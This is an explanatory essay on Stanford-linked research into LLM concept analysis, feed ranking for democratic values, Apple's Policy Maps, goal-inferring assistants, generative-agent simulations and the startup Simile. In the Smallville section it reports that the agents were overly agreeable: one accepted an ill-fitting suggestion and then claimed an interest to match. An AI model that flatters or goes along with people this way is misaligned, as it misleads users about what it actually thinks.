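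In one-hour sessions, two researchers also tried both LLooM and BERTopic on datasets they had already published on. The first, who studied hostility between US political parties, rated 18 of 20 LLooM concepts as helpful, compared with five of BERTopic's eight topics. One concept revealed a pattern the researcher hadn't noticed, in which hostile posts attacked the other party's policy positions. The second, who studied papers on interface technology, found all 16 LLooM concepts helpful, compared with eight of BERTopic's 12 topics. This researcher also wrote a new concept to test a hunch that more of the papers were using AI, and it picked up a paper whose only mention of AI was "object recognition". These reactions from people who knew the data well are encouraging, but both datasets came from papers Bernstein had co-written, so neither researcher was a complete outsider.

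A language model's own bias can enter at every step except the clustering. If it summarises comment A as a complaint about traffic, the complaint about consultation is lost before concepts form. The name it gives a pattern also affects how the pattern is framed, since "Exclusion from decisions" and "Resistance to change" might describe many of the same comments. In scoring, the model determines what counts as a complaint. LLooM agreed with human annotators about as well as they agreed with each other, but its precision was 0.70, so people rejected about three in ten of its matches.

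Lam and colleagues rely on human review to catch such errors, and analysts can trace each concept back to the texts it came from. Reviewers can spot a bad concept more easily than a missing one, because a missing concept doesn't appear on the screen. The first researcher also worried that seeing LLooM's categories first might affect later judgments.

### Turning a social-science scale into a feed

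A written test for a concept can also change what a system does. Social media feeds mostly rank posts by predicted engagement, such as likes and comments, because platforms can measure it easily. *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (Jia, Lam and colleagues, 2023) tested ranking posts by their likely effect on democracy instead. An objective function is the quantity an algorithm is designed to raise or lower, and a "societal" one comes from a social-science measure. Jia and Lam contributed equally.

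The team started with eight survey measures that political scientists use to assess anti-democratic attitudes, including dislike of the other party, support for political violence and distrust of people in general. These measures assess people's attitudes, so the team rewrote them to rate how much a post would encourage each attitude in its readers. For dislike of the other party, they looked for partisan name-calling and for emotion or exaggeration. A post with neither scored 1, one with either scored 2, and one with both scored 3. The eight ratings add up to a total from 8 to 24, and the downranking feed puts the posts with the highest totals at the bottom.

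Two researchers first rated 405 political Facebook posts by hand. In the first experiment, 1,380 US Democrats and Republicans were randomly assigned to see one of six versions of a mock feed or no feed. Those who saw a feed read 60 posts, and everyone then rated their feelings toward the other party on a 101-point "thermometer". The table compares each group's dislike of the other party with that of the group that saw the engagement-ranked feed.

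| What participants saw | Difference in dislike (points) |
|---|---|
| No feed | −8.1 |
| Anti-democratic posts ranked last | −5.0 |
| Newest posts first | −4.8 |
| Anti-democratic posts replaced | −4.5 |
| Anti-democratic posts behind warnings | −3.2 (not significant) |
| Balance of left and right sources | −1.0 (not significant) |

Downranking reduced hostility without reducing the time people spent on the feed. Warnings made participants more likely to feel that the platform threatened free speech. But a plain chronological feed reduced hostility about as much as downranking, without anyone having to rate a post. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that engagement ranking may be the main problem. Their case for the new feed is that platforms want to keep control over what they show, which gives users little reason to prefer it.

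The team then gave their rating instructions to GPT-4. On 200 posts not used to refine the prompts, its total scores correlated well with the human raters' scores (0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement on the order). In a new experiment with 558 people, dislike of the other party averaged 74.8 points with engagement ranking, 69.0 with downranking based on human ratings, and 69.3 with downranking based on GPT-4's ratings. So a language model could replace the human raters without losing the effect.

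The feeds made people less hostile to the other party, at least for a few minutes, and exploratory analyses suggested that the effect came mainly from people with weak party loyalties. The first experiment found no effect on support for undemocratic practices, such as refusing to accept a lost election, so "democratic" and "anti-democratic" don't quite describe what changed. GPT-4 also agreed with the human raters no better than chance on the part of the scale covering this support, partly because almost no posts in the test set expressed any.

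A mock feed made up entirely of political posts also contains much more politics than most people see in their own feeds. Jia and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 2% of Facebook posts are political. A large study on Facebook during the 2020 election found that switching people to a chronological feed had little effect on polarisation.

Piccardi, Saveski, Jia and colleagues, including Bernstein, tested the idea on real feeds in a 2025 paper in *Science*. (Bernstein's publication list does not name Lam as an author.) For ten days during the 2024 US presidential campaign, their software reordered the X feeds of 1,256 participants, using a language model to spot posts that expressed anti-democratic attitudes or hostility to the other party. Participants who saw fewer of these posts came to feel warmer toward the other party, and those who saw more came to feel colder, by about two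 points on a 100-point scale. There was no detectable difference between the parties.

The two-point effect is less than half the size of the effect in the mock feed, but it is more convincing evidence because people were reading their own feeds and the effect appeared in both directions. The experiment compared the new rankings with X's usual one, so it doesn't show whether a chronological feed would have done as well.

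### Who chooses the values?

Someone has to decide whether a feed should reduce partisan hostility and what counts as hostility. The scale treats emotion as a warning sign, so the feed could rank an angry post about a real abuse of power lower, along with an insult. Jia and colleagues recognise that anger can be an appropriate response to injustice, and propose balancing several values in one feed. They also acknowledge that someone could use the method to promote harmful content.

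Their main reply is that feeds already promote values, usually implicitly, and that an explicit objective at least gives people something to measure and argue about. Gordon and colleagues defended jury learning in the same way, and both defences have the same gap. A written rating scale is easier to challenge than a model trained on clicks, but only if the platform publishes it and gives someone outside the company a say in changing it. In these experiments, researchers chose the value and wrote the scale. The paper suggests involving the public in later versions but doesn't test how to do it.

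### Policy maps

At Apple, Lam worked on the rules that companies set for their own language models. *Policy Maps* (Lam, Hohman and colleagues, 2024), which Bernstein did not co-author, addresses the problem that nobody can write a rule for every possible conversation. Its tool, Policy Projector, places examples of a model's inputs and outputs on a two-dimensional map, with similar ones close together. A policy designer groups the examples into concepts, much as in LLooM, and writes if-then rules about those concepts. For an assistant that summarises messages, a rule might require the model to rewrite any summary that contains both violence and graphic details, removing the graphic details but still informing the reader of a threat.

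Twelve of Apple's safety experts tried the tool and wrote rules for problems such as summaries that guessed someone's gender wrongly or repeated hurtful names. They also found cases where blocking violent content would hide a physical threat the user needed to know about. The tool matched examples to concepts with 85.8% accuracy, and a rule can misfire when a match is wrong. The sessions show that specialists can use the map to find gaps in a policy. They were too short to show whether a released model would treat its users better, and everyone choosing the rules worked for Apple.

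### Just-in-time objectives

In *Just-In-Time Objectives*, Lam, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) argue that chatbots give bland answers because developers train them to suit everyone. Their system, Poppins, infers a few possible goals from a screenshot of the user's work, such as "clarify the abstract's research contribution", and gives each a weight from 1 to 10. It uses the top goal to generate possible feedback or small software tools, and then to choose the best of them. The user can edit the goal at any point, and so has the final say over what the AI should aim for.

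In an online experiment, 205 people submitted 410 screenshots and compared output made with an inferred goal to output from the same kind of language model given the same screenshot but no stated goal. They preferred the output made with the inferred goal 66% to 71% of the time, depending on the type of output. In an earlier study with 14 people, the win rates were 71% to 86%. Participants in the online experiment chose tasks where they thought AI might help, so the results may not apply to their other work. In hour-long sessions, 17 people rated the quality of the feedback version of Poppins at 2.0 on a scale from −3 to 3, against 1.41 for an ordinary chatbot. Lam and colleagues had not designed those sessions for statistical comparison, and the difference is significant only on a one-sided test. Poppins took one to three minutes to respond, and it needs access to the user's screen.

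It is less clear how much control people had. When the online participants chose their most important goal, they picked one of the system's three suggestions 97.8% of the time, but the suggestion with the highest weight only 42.9% of the time. If Poppins had run automatically, it would often have pursued a goal other than the one the user cared about most. In the sessions, some people said they wanted to change a tool but didn't, perhaps because it took several clicks and a few minutes' wait.

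Lam and colleagues noticed that people quickly accepted a suggested goal unless it was plainly wrong, and warn that this could steer people toward the kinds of work that language models can easily help with. One participant began with no goals and recognised a real need among the suggestions. This may be the help with half-formed aims that Gordon has called for, or the participant may have adopted the goal because it was already on the screen. Asking people to write down their own goal before they see any suggestions would help distinguish between these explanations.

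## Joon Sung Park: from generative agents to a company that simulates people

Jia, Lam and colleagues had to recruit 1,380 people to learn how a redesigned feed would affect its readers. Joon Sung Park, who also co-wrote the jury learning paper, did a doctorate at Stanford on how much a designer could learn from simulated people before recruiting real ones. Park's advisers were Bernstein and Percy Liang, who heads Stanford's centre for foundation models.

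### A community before it has members

People who start an online forum have to write its rules before they can see how members will behave. A handful of test users won't behave like thousands of strangers, and launching an untested design exposes real people to its problems. In *Social Simulacra*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2022) proposed filling the forum with invented members before real people join.

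Their tool, SimReddit, simulates a community on the discussion site Reddit. The designer supplies a goal, some rules and about ten short descriptions of members. GPT-3, an early large language model, expands these into 1,000 members and writes their posts and replies. Its training data included plenty of bad behaviour from social media, which is usually a defect but here helps the tool produce trolls. In one example, a member described as a bully and a troll insulted impressionist painters as idiots, but only expressed dislike of the paintings under the rule "be kind". The designer can also step in as a moderator, or regenerate a thread to see how else it might go.

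The team recreated 50 communities that had started after GPT-3's release. Participants compared real conversations with generated ones and picked the wrong one as real 41% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Sixteen designers then tried the tool on their own ideas. It showed them uses they had not considered, such as members of a Pittsburgh events forum looking for company on sightseeing trips, and threats such as Russian trolls in a forum on international affairs. Park and colleagues say the tool is not meant to predict what will happen. The evidence fits this limited claim, since designers can benefit from preparing for problems that never occur.

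### How a generative agent works

SimReddit's simulated members existed only in their threads. In *Generative Agents* (2023), Park, Morris and colleagues built characters that act consistently over days. A generative agent is a software character that uses a language model with memory and planning to imitate human behaviour. Its "memories" and "decisions" are text that the model writes or reads.

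The **memory stream** is a list, in plain English, of everything the character has perceived or done. It soon grows too long to fit in a prompt, so the software scores every memory and passes on the highest-ranked ones:

score = recency + importance + relevance

(The full formula gives each part a weight, but the team set all three weights to 1.) Recency is 0.995ʰ, where h is the number of game hours since the software last retrieved the memory. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 by the language model, which gave 2 to cleaning a room and 8 to asking a crush on a date. Relevance measures how similar the memory's embedding is to that of the current situation. The software then rescales each part to run from 0 to 1 across the agent's memories:

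scaled value = (value − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Suppose a friend asks Ana, an invented baker, what to buy Ben for his birthday. The software last retrieved "Ana ate toast" one hour ago and "Ben told Ana he has taken up the violin" 48 hours ago, so their recency values are 0.995 and 0.786. Their importance ratings are 1 and 5, and their relevance values 0.18 and 0.82. If recency across all Ana's memories runs from 0.70 to 1, importance from 1 to 9 and relevance from 0.10 to 0.90, the scaled scores are:

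| Memory | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana ate toast | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 1.08 |
| Ben has taken up the violin | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.69 |

The violin ranks higher even though the toast is fresher.

**Reflection** draws conclusions from these memories. Whenever the importance ratings of recent events add up to more than 150, the software shows the model the latest 100 memories and asks it for three questions they could answer. The software retrieves memories for each question, and the model writes conclusions that cite their evidence. These join the memory stream, where later reflections can build on them. The researchers asked a student character called Klaus whom he would like to spend an hour with. Without reflection, the agent named the neighbour he met most often, though the two only ever passed each other. With reflection, it chose Maria, who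 shares Klaus's interest in research.

**Planning** keeps an agent's day coherent. When the model chose Klaus's actions one moment at a time, he ate lunch at 12:00, 12:30 and 1:00. The model therefore drafts each day in five to eight parts, divides those into hours and then into stretches of 5 to 15 minutes, and revises the plan if an event requires a reaction. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, describes this loop of memory, reflection and planning as the design that makes the system work, and says that agents without it lose coherence within hours of simulated time.

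### The town of Smallville

The team put 25 agents in Smallville, a virtual town resembling the game *The Sims*, and ran it for two game days, which cost thousands of dollars. They gave Isabella, who runs a café, the intention to hold a Valentine's Day party, and gave Maria a crush on Klaus. Without further instructions, Isabella invited customers and decorated the café, and Maria asked Klaus to come. By the end, 12 other agents had heard about the party, and the researchers traced each one's knowledge to a conversation in its memory stream. Five of the 12 came, three cited other commitments, and four expressed interest but had never planned to go.

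To test the parts of the design, the researchers put questions to the agents, such as what they would be doing at ten the next morning. One hundred people ranked five sets of answers by how believable they were. Four came from versions of the agent: the full one and three with parts switched off. The fifth came from crowdworkers, each of whom had watched a replay of one agent's life and answered in character. TrueSkill, a rating system for game players, turned the rankings into scores:

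| Source of the answers | Rating |
|---|---|
| Full agent | 29.89 |
| No reflection | 26.88 |
| No reflection or planning | 25.64 |
| Crowdworkers | 22.95 |
| No memory, reflection or planning | 21.21 |

Each part of the agent helped. Park and colleagues reported a gap of eight standard deviations between the full agent and the most stripped-down one. Those standard deviations measure uncertainty about the ratings, which shrinks as more people vote, so the gap is a poor guide to how much more believable the full agent's answers were. The agents also did not outdo people in general. The crowdworkers served as a check on basic competence, and the statistical test found no significant difference between them and the weakest agent.

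The researchers also recorded errors. One agent planned to discuss politics at the party but was unsure whether there was a party. Another credited a neighbour called Adam Smith with writing *The Wealth of Nations*. Agents walked into shops after closing time and entered a one-person bathroom that was already occupied. They were also too polite, probably because developers train chatbots to be agreeable. Isabella rarely refused a suggestion for the party, even a Shakespeare reading that didn't fit the character, and later claimed to be interested in literature.

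These tests measured how believable the agents were, not how accurately they simulated real people. Smallville has no real counterpart, so nobody could check whether half of a real town would hear about such a party in two days. The agents' excessive politeness is a reason for doubt, because agreeable characters may spread news and accept invitations more readily than real people do and still look convincing.

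### Simulating 1,052 real people

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) made accuracy testable by simulating real people. An AI interviewer spoke with each of 1,052 Americans for two hours, using a script that sociologists had written for another project. The script begins with the person's life story and moves on to subjects such as race and policing. Each resulting agent is simpler than those in Smallville. The software puts the person's whole transcript into the prompt and tells the model to imitate them.

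The participants and their agents then answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and took a personality test. They also played five economic games, such as deciding how much money to share, and took part in five published experiments. Two weeks later, the participants did everything again except the interview, because an agent can hardly be expected to match answers that people themselves don't repeat. The main measure is:

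normalized accuracy = agent's accuracy / participant's own consistency

If a hypothetical participant repeats 144 of the 177 survey answers (81.4%) and the agent matches 122 of the original answers (68.9%), the agent's normalized accuracy is 122 / 144, or 0.85. The study's headline figure of 85% came from similar averages. Participants repeated 81.25% of their answers, and agents matched 68.85%, getting almost a third wrong.

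An agent could also match a person's first set of answers better than the person's own second set did, because both sets contain noise and a perfect agent would know the person's settled views. If all the questions were yes-or-no and people wavered equally on each, the formula from Gordon's disagreement deconvolution would put the chance of an answer differing from the person's settled view at about 0.10. A perfect agent would then be right about 90% of the time, and the real agents' accuracy would be about 77% of the perfect agent's.

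Agents given only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 0.71, which was 0.14 lower than the agents built from interviews. The interviews also narrowed the accuracy gap between the best- and worst-predicted political groups from 12.35 percentage points to 7.85. But in the economic games, where money was at stake, the interview-based agents' errors were not significantly smaller than the simpler agents'. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) calls the study the strongest evidence so far that an AI copy can match a particular person, but notes that it covers recorded answers to questionnaires and tasks, not live conversation or change over the years.

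The experiments offer a different kind of test, because they ask how much a change in circumstances affects people. Agents and participants agreed on which four of the five experiments showed an effect, and the sizes of their effects had a correlation of 0.98. The sizes themselves, in standard deviations, were much further apart:

| Subject of the experiment | People | Interview-based agents |
|---|---|---|
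| Intent and blame | 9.45 | 12.59 |
| Fairness and emotion | 0.40 | 1.48 |
| Intervening in conflicts | 0.90 | 2.98 |
| Dehumanisation and harm | 0.04 (not significant) | 0.09 (not significant) |
| Power and trust | 0.33 | 2.97 |

The agents exaggerated every effect, and exaggerated the last one ninefold. The high correlation comes from only five experiments, one of which had a far larger effect than the rest. Someone using these agents to choose between two messages might pick the right one but badly overestimate how much difference it would make.

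In late 2026 the team revised and retitled the paper, and reran the simulations with Claude Opus 5.5. They removed 27 survey questions that duplicated interview questions. They also stopped calling the sample representative. In the sample, 2.3% of participants had no high school degree, against a target of 10.6%, and 35.3% were Democrats, against a target of 27.0%. The agents were still too rational in the economic games, even with the newer model.

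### Simile

Park said in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Simulating Humans at Scale* that the 85% result persuaded him and his future co-founders, Bernstein and Liang, to discuss starting a company. Dina reported that Simile raised $200 million at a $2 billion valuation in July 2026, less than six months after raising $100 million. Its clients include Deloitte, the finance app Wealthfront and the pharmacy company CVS Health, which used 400,000 simulated people to study how to get patients to take their medicine. In September, Huxiu's *AI模拟赛道升温* (2026) gave the same valuation and listed Fei-Fei Li, Krishna's collaborator at Stanford, among Simile's backers.

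Clients tell Simile which population they want to understand. Simile recruits real people from that population through partners such as the polling company Gallup, collects information about them and builds agents for the client to question. Park has talked about finding the best questions to ask in 15 minutes. The 1,000-person study somewhat supports shorter interviews, since agents built from a random fifth of the interview transcript still scored 0.79 on the survey. But that survey covered social attitudes, and Simile's clients also want to predict reactions to new products, prices and earnings calls.

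Simile claims an accuracy of 85% to 99%, which Dina notes is the company's own figure. Park's account to Sequoia Capital is more precise. The company compares the real and simulated shares of people who give each answer, p and q, using the total variation distance:

distance = (|p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂| + …) / 2

Park considers a distance below 0.15 strong enough evidence for a decision. That threshold is generous. If 50% of real customers would buy a product but 64% of simulated ones would, the distance is 0.14 and the simulation passes, though an error that large could easily make the product fail. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports a distance of 0.047 on new survey questions, although results from different surveys aren't strictly comparable.

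Simulations in which agents interact are harder to check because errors can build up. Park expects some outcomes to appear despite these errors, such as a few people in a network becoming highly connected. Others, such as election results, could differ on each run, so Park would run the simulation many times and report how often each result occurs. This measures how much the simulation varies, but if all the runs share a bias, such as too much politeness, their results can be consistent and still be wrong. Huxiu reports that the industry has no common standard of accuracy, and that Aaru, a rival valued at nearly $1 billion, got its forecast of the 2024 US election wrong.

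### Do people need a model of their own?

Park argues that the leading AI models are getting better at problems with objective answers but have stopped improving at imitating people, who are often irrational and differ in their tastes. These models also learn mainly from what people say online, which can differ from what people do. Simile is therefore training its own models on behaviour, including the results of randomized experiments.

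*Finetuning LLMs for human behavior prediction in social science experiments*, a 2025 paper by Kolluri, Wu, Park and Bernstein, gives this argument some support. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a narrower set of examples, here individual people's responses in experiments. The resulting model, SOCRATES, matched the distribution of human answers in unfamiliar studies 26% better than the model it started from, according to *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*. The gain is relative, so it shows that the training helps but not that the predictions are good enough to act on.

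The most demanding independent test comes from Columbia University. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025; later version in *Science Advances*, 2026) describes a large set of preregistered studies using "digital twins", simulations of particular people. The team chose twins that had done well in earlier testing. They were built from more than 2,000 people's answers to over 500 questions, and had matched 72% of the answers held back for testing, which is 88% of the rate at which people matched their own earlier answers.

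Even so, the researchers found five distortions. The twins captured too little of what makes people individual, relied on stereotypes, represented some people better than others, showed ideological bias and were too rational. A simulation can therefore score above 85% on the usual measure and still misrepresent the people it simulates. This matters especially in market research, where a client may be paying to learn how a small group differs from everyone else.

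The finding about rationality supports Park's diagnosis, as do the economic games in the revised 1,000-person study. But the finding doesn't show that Simile's specialised models fix the problem. To show that, an outside team would have to test the models on new studies, with real people answering the same questions.

Bernstein, Jacy Reese Anthis and others called social simulation with language models "a promising research method" in the title of a 2025 position paper. Park and colleagues are more specific about the limits in the revised 1,000-person study, where they recommend simulation for exploring questions and study designs before collecting human data. They say that anyone who needs to know the size of an effect, differences between subgroups or the distribution of answers must first check that the simulation gets these right. Much of what companies want to know, such as how many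 customers would pay a higher price, requires this check.

### Consent and the people left out

The participants in the 1,000-person study had a much clearer choice about taking part than the strangers Krishna's agent questioned on Instagram or the annotators whose votes jury learning predicts. The researchers spent over six months working out the consent procedure with Stanford's ethics board. They told people beforehand that an AI would interview them, that their answers would be used to build models imitating them, and that complete anonymity was hard to guarantee. For 25 years, participants can ask to have their data removed. The consent covers academic research only, and Park and colleagues say that neither the interviews nor the resulting agents have been or will be used commercially.

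Simile therefore needs other data. Park told Sequoia Capital that, besides recruiting people, the company is discussing with clients how to use their existing customer records "in a responsible and ethical way". Someone who gave a pharmacy their details to collect a prescription has not obviously agreed to have a copy of themselves answer questions. The Stanford study's consent procedure would be a good standard, though asking millions of customers would be slow and many would refuse.

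Simulated respondents also change who gets heard. In 2023, Park and colleagues wrote that generative agents should complement the people a design affects, not replace them. Three years later, Dina described Simile's product as something companies can survey instead of running traditional market research. A September 2026 Pew Research Center report was titled *Can AI stand in for human survey-takers? Not really*. Simile still starts with real people, but each person's agent can then answer thousands of questions that the person never sees. The person can't object that a question misses the point or mention that they have changed their mind since the interview.

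### Adviser and student as business partners

Five of the revised paper's 11 authors, including Park, Bernstein and Liang, now have a financial interest in the conclusion that simulations of people are accurate. In the paper's statement of competing interests, Robb Willer, a Stanford sociologist, reports holding equity in Simile, and Jonne Kamphorst, a former postdoctoral researcher in Bernstein's lab, reports co-founding another company that simulates populations. The research also helps to sell Simile's product. Park says that a senior executive at CVS sought out the company after reading the 1,000-person study.

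According to the statement, the team also designed the study, collected the data and did the first analyses before either company existed, but revised the paper afterward. The revisions mostly reflect well on the team, which used them to admit weaknesses in the sample and warn against treating simulations as substitutes for people. The team preregistered its main analyses and has published its code, so others can check much of the work.

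The conflict is harder to manage inside the lab. Bernstein kept advising students while on leave at Simile, and a student whose experiment showed that simulations fail would be bringing him bad news about his company. Disclosing the conflict informs readers but doesn't protect the student. A second adviser with no stake in Simile would help, although Liang, Park's second adviser, could not fill that role.
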